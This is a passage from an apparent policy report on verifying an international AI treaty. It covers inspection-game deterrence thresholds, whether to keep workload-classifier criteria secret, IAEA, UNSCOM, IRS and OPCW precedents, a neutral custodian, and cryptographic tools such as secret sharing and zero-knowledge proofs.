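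The evidence in the Agency's reports is thin. In its 2014 report, the IAEA credits random inspections with improving coverage and deterrence at plants that handle material in bulk, but gives no figures. It also credits the wider use of information with exposing undeclared material or activities in "a number of cases". Neither claim depends on keeping the plan secret from the state. The Additional Protocol widened inspectors' access in many countries during the same years, so it is hard to know how much better planning contributed to any later success, and nobody can count the violations that both the old and the new systems missed.

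The figures on cost are more specific but do not settle much either.

| Group of states in 2014 | Had state-level approaches | Share of safeguarded material | Share of the Agency's safeguards budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| 53 with the broader conclusion and integrated safeguards | Yes | 75% | About 50% |
| 54 with an Additional Protocol but no broader conclusion | No | 2% | About 8% |
| 55 with a comprehensive agreement only | No | 2% | More than 20% |

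The Director General presents the first row as a gain in efficiency. States with plans cost far less than the others relative to their share of material, but a country with a large nuclear industry is likely to be cheaper to inspect per kilogram than one with a single small reactor. The other two rows show that other factors also have a large effect on cost. Those groups were about the same size, held the same share of material and had no state-level approaches, yet one cost more than twice as much as the other. The 2014 report does not compare the same states before and after they received their plans, which would be more informative.

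According to the IAEA's 2013 report, inspectors generally spend less effort in the field in states with the broader conclusion than they did under the first generation of plans. That supports the claim of lower costs, but it doesn't show whether detection held up, and fewer visits could also mean fewer chances to notice something.

### Random choice and expert judgement

The Agency's experience suggests that governments accept a secret choice more readily when it is made at random. Random sampling has been part of the model agreement since the 1970s, and governments did not object to it in 2012. They objected to the use of staff judgement in the plan, through the factors about each state and the choice of information. A random draw treats both parties to an AI treaty alike and requires no opinion about either. If one government instead used a secret assessment to choose which of its rival's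 data centres to examine, the rival would have the same grounds for complaint as Russia, and there would be no international staff to vouch for the procedure.

Some nuclear plants already use a "mailbox" scheme similar to the arrangement Cankaya proposes for AI data centres. The operator sends the Agency time-stamped electronic declarations of what the plant is doing and cannot take them back. Inspectors then check declarations at random, sometimes arriving without warning. Both the scheme and short-notice visits depend on the operator's consent, and the Agency has to find another measure if a state cannot make the arrangements. An AI treaty could avoid that weakness by making the records and random checks compulsory from the start.

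## When uncertainty about detection deters a violation

Random checks on sealed records can stay secret until inspectors make the draw, but the inspected state will still estimate its chance of being caught. Game theorists have studied how that estimate affects cheating since the early 1960s, when they modelled inspections for a nuclear test ban. *Inspection games in arms control* (Avenhaus, Canty and colleagues, 1996) defines inspection games as mathematical models of an inspector who verifies that another party keeps an obligation it may want to break. In these models, making the other party uncertain about detection sometimes deters a violation and sometimes encourages one.

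### The deterrence threshold

Suppose a state gains g from secretly training a forbidden model if nobody notices, and loses L if inspectors catch it, both measured against complying. If the probability of detection is p, the state can expect (1 − p)g − pL from cheating. This is zero or less, so that cheating does not pay, when

p ≥ g / (g + L).

| Gain if undetected (g) | Loss if caught (L) | Detection probability needed to deter |
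|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | 0.10 |
| 1 | 4 | 0.20 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.50 |
| 20 | 1 | 0.95 |

A weak detector can therefore deter if the penalty is severe. The refitted classifier's worst white-box result of 43 per cent would be more than enough if a caught state lost four times what it hoped to gain, but too little if the loss only equalled the hoped-for gain. However, 43 per cent is a rate from short experiments, whereas p is the chance of catching the whole run early enough to respond.

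A state with several ways to cheat will choose the one least likely to be detected. Baker and colleagues therefore put a verification system's detection probability at roughly that of its weakest part. If a classifier catches 60 per cent of runs in declared data centres but inspectors would find only 10 per cent of secret ones, the relevant p is about 0.1.

False alarms raise the threshold. Weissenberger (1991), in *Treaty Verification with an Uncertain Partner*, worked this out for a treaty that limits the size of nuclear tests, where inspectors challenge any test whose measured size exceeds a decision threshold. If a complying state faces a false accusation with probability f and loses F from it, deterrence requires

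p ≥ (g + fF) / (g + L).

With g = 1, L = 4 and F = 5, a false-alarm probability of 3 per cent raises the required detection probability from 0.20 to 0.23, and one of 20 per cent raises it to 0.40. A state that expects to be accused even if it complies has less to lose by cheating. Weissenberger assumed that a false challenge hurts a state more than a deserved one, because a violator at least keeps something from the violation.

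In his model, the inspector does best to choose the decision threshold that only just deters, since this causes the fewest false alarms. But a slight error in setting it loses deterrence altogether, so he thought it natural to leave a margin. An inspecting state would need a margin because it can only guess at its rival's g and L.

### Only the average estimate counts

The inspected state may not know p. Suppose it thinks the detector is equally likely to catch 60 per cent of violations or 10 per cent. Its expected result from cheating is then the same as with a detector known to catch 35 per cent, the average of the two. A risk-neutral state therefore responds only to its average estimate of p, and uncertainty alone adds no deterrence. The same is true of a cautious state if g and L already reflect how strongly it feels about each outcome.

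Secrecy can still help an inspecting state with a weak detector, as long as the inspected state thinks the detector is likely enough to be strong. Suppose that strong detectors catch 60 per cent of violations, weak ones catch 10 per cent, and the inspected state cannot tell which it faces. If it believes the detector is strong with probability q, it expects to be caught with probability 0.6q + 0.1(1 − q). If a 20 per cent chance of being caught is enough to deter it, secrecy deters when q is at least 0.2. If deterring it takes a 50 per cent chance, q has to be at least 0.8.

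Uncertainty about whether a detector is strong or weak deters the inspected state only until it learns more. The state complies if it thinks the two equally likely, but it will cheat if it then works out from verdicts on permitted work that the detector is weak.

Uncertainty also weakens deterrence when a cheater faces several audits. A detector known to catch 35 per cent of violations in each audit has a 73 per cent chance of catching a violation at least once in three independent audits. If the detector might be either the strong or the weak one, the chance is only 60 per cent, even though the average for a single audit is still 35 per cent. This is because a weak detector is weak in all three audits, while extra audits add little to a strong one, which has probably already caught the cheater.

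### When silence looks like weakness

An inspecting state with a strong detector has a reason to prove it. Suppose it doesn't know whether the lowest chance of detection that would deter its rival is 0.2 or 0.5. If the rival thinks strong and weak detectors are equally likely, it estimates its chance of being caught at 0.35, which deters it only if its threshold is 0.2. By proving that its detector catches 60 per cent of violations, the inspecting state would deter the rival in both cases. But if every inspecting state with a strong detector would do this, the rival can conclude that a state that offers no proof has a weak detector. The rival's estimate then falls to 0.1, which is below both thresholds. Economists call this process unravelling.

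*Strategic Ambiguity and Arms Proliferation* (Baliga and Sjöström, 2008) examines when such silence can last in the case of weapons of mass destruction. A small country, which may or may not have these weapons, can refuse inspections to keep a stronger rival uncertain. The paper gives the example of Iraq, which had no such weapons in the late 1990s. Saddam Hussein rejected a suggestion to remove all doubt about this because he thought it would embolden his enemies to attack.

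In their model, an armed country may stay silent about its weapons even though revealing them could deter an attack. The rival fears that the weapons belong to a reckless leader who might share them with terrorists, so revealing them could instead provoke an attack. If the rival had no such fear, the only stable outcome would be for armed countries to reveal their weapons, and the rival could then infer from silence that a country had none.

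An inspecting state with a strong detector may stay silent because proving the detector's strength would help a cheater. Suppose the only way to prove it is to reveal the detection criterion, which lowers the detection rate from 60 to 40 per cent. The state would still deter a rival that is deterred by a 20 per cent chance of detection, but silence already does that. It would not deter a rival that is deterred only by a 50 per cent chance. Because the state gains nothing from proof, its silence is not a sign of weakness. If it could prove the detection rate without revealing the criterion, this reason for silence would no longer apply, and its rival would have good reason to ask why it had not done so.

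### How good a detector is and how it works

The detection rate and the detection criterion are therefore separate secrets. Knowing that a detector catches 60 per cent of disguised runs helps a state decide whether to cheat, but does not reveal which disguise to use. An inspecting state whose rate is comfortably above its rival's threshold gains by publishing the rate and hiding at least the current version of the criterion. If the rate is below the threshold, publishing it shows the rival that it would gain by cheating.

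A published detection probability can mislead unless the false-alarm rate is published with it. *Why a Good Verification System Can Give Ambiguous Evidence* (O'Neill, 1991) describes a scale that the US intelligence community used in the 1970s. It rated a system "high confidence" if it would detect a violation with a probability of 90 to 100 per cent, and "low" at 10 to 50 per cent. O'Neill points out that a government could reach 100 per cent by treating any evidence as proof, but it would then also accuse every innocent state.

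The detection rate also depends on what the cheater knows about the criterion, as the gap between 95 and 43 per cent in Rahman and Tajdari's tests shows. If the inspecting state published only the higher figure, a rival that had obtained the criterion would know that the figure did not apply to it. The lower figure is for a rival that has seen only the previous version. If that rate is enough to deter a violation, the inspecting state needs to keep only its latest version secret.

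A detector designed for an informed cheater also performs better against one. *Game-Theoretic Neyman-Pearson Detection to Combat Strategic Evasion* (Hu, Chen and Zhu, 2022) compares two detectors facing an attacker who knows how detection works and can alter the signals with some effort. One treated every signal as genuine, and its detection rate fell to zero as the effort needed to alter signals approached zero. The other used a rule adjusted for tampering and did better, though still worse than a detector that faces no attacker. These are mathematical results with a case study on computer intrusions, and nobody has repeated the comparison on chips.

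### Announcing the inspection plan

Inspections cost money and use up political goodwill. If an inspecting state were sure that its rival was complying, it would prefer not to inspect, and a rival that foresaw this would cheat. *Putting the Other Side "On Notice" Can Induce Compliance in Arms Control* (Kilgour and Brams, 1992) models this problem with an imperfect detector. When both sides choose at the same time, the game has three possible equilibria, or stable outcomes, and the inspected state is not certain to comply in any of them.

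They then let the inspector announce its strategy first and commit to it. If its detection probability is above a certain threshold, the announcement deters violations with certainty, and in general both sides end up better off. Avenhaus and Okada (1992), in *Statistical Criteria for Sequential Inspector-Leadership Games*, reached a similar result for inspections over time that can produce false alarms. If the inspector tells the other side its procedures in advance, the other side will comply under reasonable assumptions. *Inspection games* (Avenhaus, Von Stengel and Zamir, 2002), a survey of the field, covers this approach, known as inspector leadership.

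Inspectors who announce their strategy disclose the probability that they will examine a run, but not which runs they will examine. If they examine a run with probability r and an examination catches a violation with probability d, the chance of detection is rd, so r must be at least the deterrence threshold divided by d.

| Detection rate per examination | Share of runs to examine, threshold 0.2 | Share of runs to examine, threshold 0.5 |
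|---|---|---|
| 95% | 21% | 53% |
| 43% | 47% | More than 100%, so deterrence fails |

Better detectors need fewer inspections. In *Arms Control Verification and Other Games Involving Imperfect Detection*, Wittman (1989) described states' less frequent use of better verification technology as one of the "paradoxes of information."

*Recursive Inspection Games* (von Stengel, 2014) studies an inspector with a limited number of visits to spread over many periods, where a visit always reveals a violation under way. The inspector uses the same probability of a visit in each period whether or not it announces that probability. With the announcement, however, the inspected state acts legally for as long as visits remain, instead of sometimes risking a violation. This improves the inspector's expected result and leaves the state's unchanged.

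Von Stengel's formulas can be applied to a treaty that allows one visit a year, where a violation could happen in any month and the penalty is four times the gain. The inspector visits in the first month with probability 1/16, in the second with probability 1/15 if it has not yet visited, and so on. A visit still unused by the last month is certain to take place then. If the inspector loses 1 from an undetected violation and 0.5 from a detected one, announcing this plan cuts its expected loss from 0.96 to 0.69.

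The loss remains large because the inspected state knows how many visits are left. Once the year's only visit is over, it can violate safely, and there is a 69 per cent chance that the visit comes before the last month. With three visits a year, the chance that all three come before the last month is still 22 per cent. Inspectors could instead wait until the year ends and examine sealed records for three of the twelve months, chosen at random. Each month would then have a 25 per cent chance of being examined, above the 20 per cent threshold, and the state would comply all year. This assumes that the records expose a violation as reliably as a visit and that the penalty is as heavy when it comes at the end of the year.

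The inspector also has to keep its word. Weissenberger noted that an inspector who has already induced compliance would be tempted to stop raising alarms, because every remaining alarm would be false. Von Stengel suggests using a roulette wheel or another device whose probability the other side can verify. *Computing Equilibria with Partial Commitment* (2016) gives the usual argument for commitment in security games, that a defender can build a reputation for playing a particular random strategy. An inspector under a new AI treaty would have no such reputation, so the treaty's text would have to make the audit rates obligations. The IAEA's published goals of 90, 50 and 20 per cent come close to announcing a strategy and hiding only the draw, although its state-level approaches keep much more than the draw confidential.

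### Secrecy compared with commitment

In security games, a defender with too few guards to cover every possible target faces the same choice. Xu, Jiang and colleagues (2015), in *Security Games with Information Leakage*, explain that most models assume the attacker knows the probability of finding a guard at each place, but not where the guards are that day. They studied what happens if some of the day's assignment leaks. The defender then needs a different strategy, and even in very simple games, nobody knows a fast general method for an essential step in finding the best one. Under a treaty, the danger of such a leak is greatest when operators can see inspectors preparing a visit.

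In one class of security games, a defender loses nothing by announcing its probabilities. *Stackelberg vs. Nash in Security Games* (2014) shows that the defender in these games should play the same strategy whether it commits first or both sides move at once, though the attacker's behaviour differs. The defender therefore does not have to work out whether the attacker has been watching.

In 2017, Qingyu Guo and colleagues compared hiding the number of guards with commitment and found that either could serve the defender better, depending on what both sides stood to gain and lose. An inspecting state could similarly hide how many audits it can carry out or how many good detectors it has. This resembles the case of the strong and weak detectors, where secrecy helps only if the inspected state's average estimate stays above its threshold.

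### Evidence from tax audits

Tax authorities are a closer comparison than guards, because a taxpayer, like an inspected state, weighs the gain from cheating against a penalty and an uncertain chance of detection. The US Internal Revenue Service keeps secret the formula it uses to score returns for audit.

Theory predicts that vague audit odds will deter people who dislike unknown probabilities more than known ones, an attitude economists call ambiguity aversion. Suppose a taxpayer knows only that the chance of an audit lies between 10 and 30 per cent. Someone who averages the two would act as if it were 20 per cent. A pessimist who gives the higher figure a weight of 0.7 would act as if it were 24 per cent, and an optimist who gives it 0.3 would act as if it were 16 per cent. If cheating is worthwhile only when the chance of an audit is below 20 per cent, the pessimist would be deterred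 but the optimist would be tempted to cheat.

The economists James Alm, Betty Jackson and Michael McKee tested how uncertainty affects tax reporting in laboratory experiments in the early 1990s. Participants received income, decided how much to report for tax, and risked an audit and a fine. Uncertainty about the rules, including the chance of an audit, led them to report more when they got nothing back for their taxes, but less when the taxes paid for something the whole group shared.

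The same could happen under a treaty, which is also meant to provide a shared benefit. A state that complies partly because it expects the treaty to work may take vague enforcement as a sign that it will not. But the behavior of people playing for small sums is weak evidence of how governments would act, since governments have experts to estimate the odds of detection. Those experts could build surrogate classifiers to narrow the range of their estimates, which would remove much of the ambiguity.

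### Detection years later

A violator also has to consider future tests, whose criteria can't be stolen because they don't exist yet. Anti-doping agencies store samples and can charge athletes up to ten years later. The International Olympic Committee retested samples from the 2008 and 2012 Games with newer methods and caught more than 100 athletes who had escaped detection.

Stored records of chip activity would create the same uncertainty. Suppose the chance of immediate detection is only 10 per cent, with g = 1 and L = 4, so that cheating is worthwhile without records. If records let inspectors catch an initially undetected violation later with probability s, and the violator then loses M, deterrence requires sM to be at least about 0.56. If M is 4, a 14 per cent chance of later detection is enough. If M is only 0.5, even certain later detection would not deter cheating.

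M is likely to be smaller for a state than for an athlete. Olympic officials can take back much of an athlete's gain by stripping the medal, but a state that has trained a model can copy it, use it and deny having kept it. The IAEA's safeguards aim to deter violations "by the risk of early detection", and *Inspection Games over Time* (Avenhaus and Krieger, 2020) adopts this as the inspector's main objective.

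In *Agreements Have a Clock*, Gan (2026) models how quickly a response to cheating loses its value during a pause in advanced AI development. One country leads another by six months. Both stop developing more capable systems, but their computing power keeps growing, so a country that cheats needs less and less time to catch up. At the start, the follower would need 12 months to reach the leader's frozen position. After two years, it would need only 5.74 months. As the time to respond shrinks, deterrence takes more monitoring, until the monitoring costs more than either country gains from cooperating.

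In Gan's example this happens after 18.9 months. Halving the cost of monitoring extends the period to 31.8 months, while doubling it rules out cooperation from the start. These figures depend on assumed payoffs and are not forecasts. In the simple inspection game, a response that comes too late reduces L. If L falls from 4 to 1 as computing power grows, the required detection probability rises from 0.2 to 0.5, and published rates between those values no longer deter violations.

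Repeated audits can make up for part of this if the violation continues. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) gives the example of an auditor who inspects 8 of 20 controls and spots a fault in an inspected control 80 per cent of the time. One audit has a 32 per cent chance of finding a given fault, and three yearly audits have a 69 per cent chance if their misses are independent. But three years is longer than any of the response times in Gan's example.

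### Governments that misjudge the odds or accept any risk

All these calculations use the inspected state's own estimate of p, which may be wrong. Suppose its engineers have practised on a surrogate and tell their leaders that the chance of detection is 15 per cent, when the real detector catches 60 per cent of violations. Because the estimate is below their threshold of 0.2, the leaders approve the run. They expect a gain of 0.25 but face an average loss of 2. The inspecting state also loses, because it wanted compliance and now has either a crisis or an undetected forbidden model. Publishing a detection rate that the other side can check prevents this error. Under secrecy, engineers who want their project approved have a reason to report low odds of detection.

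The inspecting state can also misread the situation. O'Neill showed that a better detector may leave it less sure what an alarm means. Suppose it thinks there is a 30 per cent chance that its rival is cheating, and an alarm is 10 times as likely for a cheater as for an honest state. After an alarm, it should raise that estimate to 81 per cent. Suppose it then installs a detector whose alarms are 30 times as likely for a cheater, and the rival knows this and is deterred, so the chance of cheating before any alarm falls to 3 per cent. An alarm now raises the chance to only about 48 per cent. O'Neill regarded this doubt as a result of successful deterrence rather than a fault in the detector. It is another reason to treat an alarm as a trigger for checking records.

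Some governments may accept any risk. If a government believes that a forbidden model would decide its survival, g may be 20 times L, and deterring it would take a 95 per cent chance of detection. Weissenberger called a state that no available detector can deter a "Violator", one that cheats only if detection is weak "Deterrable", and one that never cheats a "Complier". An inspector does not know which type it faces and must assign probabilities to the three. If the Deterrable type is likely enough, the inspector should set its decision threshold to deter. Otherwise it should give up on deterrence and weigh the value of catching a violation against the harm of a false alarm, given how likely it thinks each is.

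The value of secrecy also depends on the type of state. Announced detection rates have no effect on a Violator, but a published criterion would help it disguise its run. Inspectors need to detect that run early enough to respond, and hiding the criterion may give them more time. A Deterrable state has to believe that inspectors would probably catch it, and a credible detection rate matters far more for that than knowing the criterion.

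## Giving the secret to an international body

If an inspecting state publishes its classifier's detection rate but keeps the criterion secret, its rival has to take the rate on trust. The two states could instead give the secret parts of a shared classifier to a custodian, a body that belongs to neither government. The custodian could measure the detection rate and report it to both states without revealing to either how the classifier works. It would have to protect the criterion from both governments, which have large intelligence services and would gain from stealing it.

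### What the custodian would hold

The table gives one division of the work that would keep the criterion from both governments.

| Secret | Who produces it | Who else sees it | Remedy after a leak |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parameters and threshold | The custodian's engineers | Neither government | Refit on new labelled runs and test again |
| Reserve features | The custodian's engineers | Neither government | Find others, if the sensors still offer any |
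| Audit schedule | A random draw | The operator, when an audit begins | Draw again |
| Verdicts | The classifier | Both governments, as totals and confirmed violations | None |

The custodian would need its own engineers, so that neither government took part in fitting the classifier. Both states could contribute labelled runs from their own chips, and the custodian could add disguised runs that neither state had seen. Before each new version went into use, both states could test a sealed copy on their permitted work.

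Sharing verdicts with governments is risky because those governments might also cheat. If the custodian reported every alarm in China to Washington, American officials would learn about Chinese workloads and also something about the classifier that monitors their own chips. The custodian could instead request the records of suspicious runs itself, mix in random requests, and report a violation only after rerunning the computation had confirmed it. But governments could not then judge the evidence for themselves, which the test-ban treaty allows them to do.

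Published proposals leave most of this open. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a draft treaty that forbids training runs above 10^24 operations and monitors those above 10^22. Monitoring would start by distinguishing training from inference. A technical body would coordinate verification under an executive council, whose first members would be the United States and China. The draft's outline of these bodies does not assign the detection criteria to either. The draft also includes a commitment to support the United States' and China's own efforts to verify compliance, which would be hard to combine with a custodian that withholds information from both.

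Scher and Thiergart mention "an international authority" that could change what monitoring devices do over time, but set institutional details aside. In their summary, Baker and colleagues discuss who should approve enforcement but not who should keep the detection criteria. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes an International AI Agency to set standards, monitor and inspect. It treats inspections as a distant goal, since the IAEA took thirteen years after its founding to reach a model inspection agreement.

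### The Special Commission in Iraq

From 1991, the United Nations Special Commission (UNSCOM) worked to find and destroy Iraq's forbidden weapons. It relied mainly on staff lent and paid by governments. It had cameras at more than 300 Iraqi sites, and from March 1996 it relayed their pictures to Baghdad by radio, with Iraq's consent.

Gellman (1999) reported in the Washington Post, based on documents and unnamed officials, that the American technicians who built the relay stations were intelligence operatives. They had hidden antennas in the stations to intercept ordinary Iraqi military communications, which had little to do with forbidden weapons. Neither of UNSCOM's two successive chairmen knew about this. US officials had considered the risk that the operation would discredit international arms control, but decided that discovery was unlikely.

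UNSCOM did know about another eavesdropping operation, which it used to learn how Iraq hid its weapons. Former inspector Scott Ritter said in an interview reproduced by Global Policy Forum that the UN ran this operation until the United States took it over in March 1998. American officials passed on the intercepts relevant to disarmament and kept the rest, according to Arms Control Today's *UN Creates New Panel to Review Iraqi Disarmament*. Press reports claimed that the information helped Washington choose targets for its December 1998 air strikes. A US spokesman, quoted by CBS News, denied that intelligence gathered to support UNSCOM had served to undermine the Iraqi regime.

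The US government did not confirm the hidden antennas. Rolf Ekeus, UNSCOM's first chairman, doubted the story because Iraqi technicians kept dismantling the relay stations and should have noticed anything extra. If Gellman's sources were right, the technicians handled the equipment and still missed the antennas. The same could happen under any AI treaty that relies on each side to vet the other's monitoring devices.

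Iraq had barred the inspectors before these reports appeared, so the scandal did not end the inspections, but it made them harder to restart under the same body, which Russia wanted to abolish. A UN panel chaired by the Brazilian diplomat Celso Amorim recommended a clear UN identity, fewer staff on loan, independent purchasing of equipment, and intelligence that flowed only from governments to the inspectors (Amorim, 1999, *Letter dated 27 March 1999, from the Chairman of the Panels*).

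UNSCOM's successor adopted much of this. Its organisational plan, United Nations (2000), made most inspectors UN employees who could not take instructions from any government. It named one office, besides the chairman, to receive intelligence, and restricted sensitive files to staff who needed them. The change also meant losing experience, because about two-thirds of UNSCOM's professional staff had left by then. Hans Blix, who led the new body, still thought in 2002 that the disclosures had badly hurt the UN's credibility, according to the Los Angeles Times (2002).

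UNSCOM's trouble came from the member states that supplied its staff and equipment. An international body holding the secret criteria would run the same risk if American engineers fitted its classifier or a Chinese company made its sensors.

### Leak allegations and a hacking attempt

The International Atomic Energy Agency has faced accusations that it passes on what it learns. On 24 June 2025, after Israel and the United States had bombed Iranian nuclear sites, Russia's foreign minister, Sergey Lavrov, said he saw no safeguards against leaks of inspection information (TASS, *Lavrov worries potential IAEA inspections of Iranian facilities could be leaked*). In July an adviser to the speaker of Iran's parliament accused the Agency's head, Rafael Grossi, of giving Israel the names of Iranian nuclear scientists (Shafaq News, *Iran bars IAEA chief over alleged leaks to Israel*, 2025). By then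 Iran had passed a law suspending cooperation with the Agency.

The Jerusalem Post (2025) reported that Grossi called the claims that his agency had helped Israel "lies" and said that the bombed sites were already well known. He may well be right, but an agency cannot prove that none of its staff ever passed on information. The newspaper also reported that Iran had published material, possibly hacked, to discredit Grossi, which complicates Iran's complaint.

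Leaks of the Agency's confidential reports are better documented. Asharq Al-Awsat's *Iran Vows Legal Action over IAEA Confidential Report Leak* describes a complaint by Iran's envoy, Kazem Gharibabadi, that reports reached the press before the Agency had declassified them. Reuters had described one such report the week before. The Agency circulates these reports to member governments, so any of them could be the source. Gharibabadi blamed both the amount of detail in the reports and the way the Agency distributes them. There would be much less to leak if a custodian sent out only totals and confirmed violations.

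An allegation of leaks can do damage whether or not it is true. In September 2026 Grossi told the Agency's board that Iran had given no information on its declared nuclear material and that inspectors had no access to the sites (Kamiar, 2026, *IAEA says Iran blocking nuclear inspectors as Hormuz threats mount*). The war and Iran's older quarrels with the board also explain this, but the claim of leaks gave Tehran a public reason to shut inspectors out.

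Members can also try to steal from the bodies they belong to. On 13 April 2018 Dutch intelligence stopped four Russian officers who had set up equipment near the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) in The Hague and were preparing to enter its networks, according to ASDNews' *Netherlands Defence Intelligence and Security Service disrupts Russian cyber operation targeting OPCW* (2018). Russia is a member of the OPCW. The organisation was then due to analyse a chemical attack in Douma, Syria, according to the UK government's *Minister for Europe statement*.

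The OPCW depended on its host country for this defence. Its statement, OPCW (2018), describes the Netherlands as responsible for protecting its headquarters. An AI custodian would need a host with a strong security service that neither the United States nor China suspected of working for the other. That service would also be unusually well placed to spy on the custodian.

### A secret formula that has lasted

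The US Internal Revenue Service (IRS) has kept its audit formula, the discriminant function (DIF), secret for decades. The formula rates each return by how likely an audit is to find errors. A tax lawyer quoted in Bloomberg Law's *IRS Uses Secret Computer Scores To Select Tax Returns for Auditing* (2011) called the process "highly secretive within the service", which suggests that few of the agency's own staff know the formula. A statute also protects it. According to the IRS's *Scores Used to Flag Returns for Audit Not Subject to Disclosure* (2019), no law requires the agency to disclose its standards for choosing returns to audit, and this protection covers DIF scores.

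However, staff of the GAO, which audits federal agencies for Congress, may see tax returns and related information in order to audit the IRS, under rules set out in the IRS's *11.3.23 Disclosure to the Government Accountability Office (GAO)*. A congressional committee has 30 days to object. The GAO's *IRS Return Selection* could therefore report how many returns the DIF process identified and how many went on to a field audit, without revealing the formula.

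Outsiders have also found weaknesses this way. According to Tax Notes, the Treasury's inspector general for tax examined 1,142 audited returns that reported business losses of at least $100,000. The audits led to an average assessment of $53,183. Other IRS projects had shown that such returns were more productive to audit than those DIF selected, but the division responsible still used DIF to choose most of its audits.

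Outside review can be slow, though. In a 2024 report on a different IRS selection system, the GAO found that risk scores varied by sex and that the IRS had not updated them since 2001. A state that suspected bias in a treaty classifier would not accept a delay of two decades before an auditor found it.

The tax formula is workable because one legislature wrote the secrecy rule, gave auditors their access and can change both, and because a taxpayer who distrusts the arrangement cannot withdraw from it. Two rival states have no common legislature, and either could leave the treaty.

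The IRS also uses the score only to select returns for audit. A taxpayer who disputes the audit's result argues about income and receipts, so the IRS can win the case without explaining the score. A treaty could copy this fully by using the custodian's alarms only to trigger inspections.

An outside auditor is possible under a treaty but harder to arrange. The GAO answers to the same government as the IRS, while a custodian's auditors would have to satisfy two governments without working for either. The tax formula's continued secrecy is also weak evidence of how long a secret would last against the United States or China, because most taxpayers act alone and have no intelligence service.

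### Staff and stolen secrets

Most people who can build a good workload classifier probably work in the countries that would need to be monitored under a treaty, or for companies based there. UN employment rules forbid officials to take instructions from their governments, but an engineer would still know the detection criteria after leaving. Hiring only from other countries would reduce the pressure governments could put on staff, but it would mean somewhat less skilled staff and would not stop a government from recruiting one of them later.

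A body with a small staff is less likely to leak the criterion. Suppose, for illustration, that each person who knows it has a 1 per cent chance per year of leaking it, independently of the others. With 20 people, the chance of at least one leak in a year is 18 per cent. Adding ten auditors who also see the criterion raises it to 26 per cent. Auditors who judge only the results, as outsiders can with the tax formula, would avoid that increase.

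The custodian may not notice a theft. Dutch officers caught the team in The Hague, but UNSCOM's technicians detected unexplained radio bursts and could not identify their source. The custodian would therefore do better to replace its secrets on a fixed schedule than to wait for evidence of a leak. It could keep a tested spare classifier ready and run it on stored readings too.

A fixed replacement schedule also removes a reason to allege leaks falsely. If a suspected leak allowed a state to suspend monitoring until the custodian had rebuilt its classifier, a state that wanted a few unmonitored months would only have to allege one. The treaty could instead bring the next replacement forward after an allegation and keep the sensors running.

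### Checking the custodian

The measures that protect the criterion from governments also make the custodian hard to check. A director who favoured one side could set a lower threshold for the other, ignore some alarms, or tell a friendly government which features to avoid. Baker and colleagues warn that unrestrained verification could concentrate information and power, and want several parties to approve any enforcement. The danger grows if the custodian can change what devices inside data centres do, since some devices Scher and Thiergart discuss could restrict chips as well as monitor them.

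The two states could test the custodian by agreeing that each may secretly run a few small training jobs a year, register them beforehand in a sealed record, and open the record after the custodian has reported. If the custodian caught six out of six, a government could be 95 per cent confident that it catches more than 60 per cent of such runs. Having a third party pick the dates at random would keep the timing unpredictable.

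These tests would expose a custodian that was careless or consistently favoured one side, but not an official who had sold the criterion and otherwise did the job well. A government would also be reluctant to use its best disguises in the tests, so the measured detection rate might overstate the chance of catching a determined cheater. The states could limit the damage from any one betrayal by using cryptography to divide the secrets so that no single official holds them all.

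## Splitting or sealing the secret with cryptography

One dishonest official who knows all of a detection criterion can leak it. Cryptography lets a group hold a secret that no member knows and compute with it without revealing it. The group can also seal the secret so that nobody can change it unnoticed, and prove facts about it without showing it. A treaty could apply these tools to a workload classifier, but the states would still have to trust the sensors that feed it and some of the chips that run it.

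### Dividing a secret and computing with it

Adi Shamir published the standard method of secret sharing in 1979. If the secret is a threshold of 0.42, written as 42, the custodian draws a random number, say 17, and gives three officials the values of 42 + 17x at x = 1, 2 and 3, which are 59, 76 and 93. Any two officials can draw the straight line through their points and read off its height at x = 0, which is 42. One official cannot, because lines through a single point can reach any height at x = 0. Real systems calculate with remainders after division by a prime number, so that one share does not even narrow the range of possible secrets.

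The custodian can use a curve instead of the line to require shares from three of five officials. If each official again has an independent 1 per cent chance of leaking per year and all five know the criterion, the chance of a leak is about 5 per cent a year. If they hold shares instead, three of them must leak, and the chance falls to about one in 100,000. The real risk is higher because a government that recruits officials would try to recruit more than one.

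Secret sharing protects a criterion in storage, but a computer that combines the shares to use them holds the whole criterion. Joint computation avoids this. Suppose the inspecting state knows whether its rule treats a certain memory pattern as suspicious, and the inspected state knows whether its chip showed that pattern. They want an alarm only if both answers are yes. The inspecting state prepares four encrypted entries, one for each pair of answers, and makes a random key for each possible answer. It hands over the key for its own answer. The inspected state gets the key for its answer through oblivious transfer, a procedure that hides which key it took. The two keys together open one entry, which holds the result.

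Larger computations chain many such tables into a "garbled circuit". *Secure Decision Forest Evaluation*, a 2021 paper, uses garbled circuits, among other tools, to run a decision forest that stays hidden from the party whose data it classifies. The output can still reveal an input. If the chip showed the pattern, the inspected state learns the rule from whether the alarm sounds.

### Sealing a secret and proving facts about it

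A state can commit to its classifier without revealing it by publishing a hash of the classifier combined with a long random string. Without the string, a rival could discover a secret threshold with two decimal places by hashing all 101 values from 0.00 to 1.00. To reveal the classifier later, the state publishes it with the string, and anyone can hash them again and compare the result with the original hash.

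Seals also let two states draw a random number that neither controls. To choose one of twelve months for an audit, each state seals a number from 0 to 11, and then both open their seals. If the numbers are 7 and 9, the sum is 16, which leaves a remainder of 4 when divided by 12. Counting January as 0, that is May. The result is random as long as at least one state chose at random. A state that dislikes the result could refuse to open its seal, so the treaty would have to count a refusal as a failed audit.

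A zero-knowledge proof convinces someone that a statement is true without revealing anything else. Suppose a colour-blind inspector holds two balls that look the same to her, and their owner claims that they differ in colour. She hides them behind her back, swaps them or leaves them as they were, then shows them again and asks the owner whether she swapped them. A bluffer would guess right half the time, so the chance of a bluffer giving 20 correct answers in a row is about one in a million. After 20 correct answers, she can be confident that the colours differ, though she still does not know what they are.

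### Proofs about a hidden forest

*Zero Knowledge Proofs for Decision Tree Predictions and Accuracy* (Zhang, Fang and colleagues, 2020) applies this kind of proof to decision trees. In a decision tree, a path of questions leads from the root to a leaf, which gives the verdict. The owner proves that the sealed tree contains a path that fits the input and ends in the stated verdict, without revealing the questions.

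An inspecting state could use such proofs on a forest like Rahman and Tajdari's in four steps:

1. It seals the forest and the threshold.
2. Both states choose test workloads. They do this after the sealing, so that the owner cannot fit the forest to the tests.
3. The owner proves how many of the tests the sealed forest classifies correctly.
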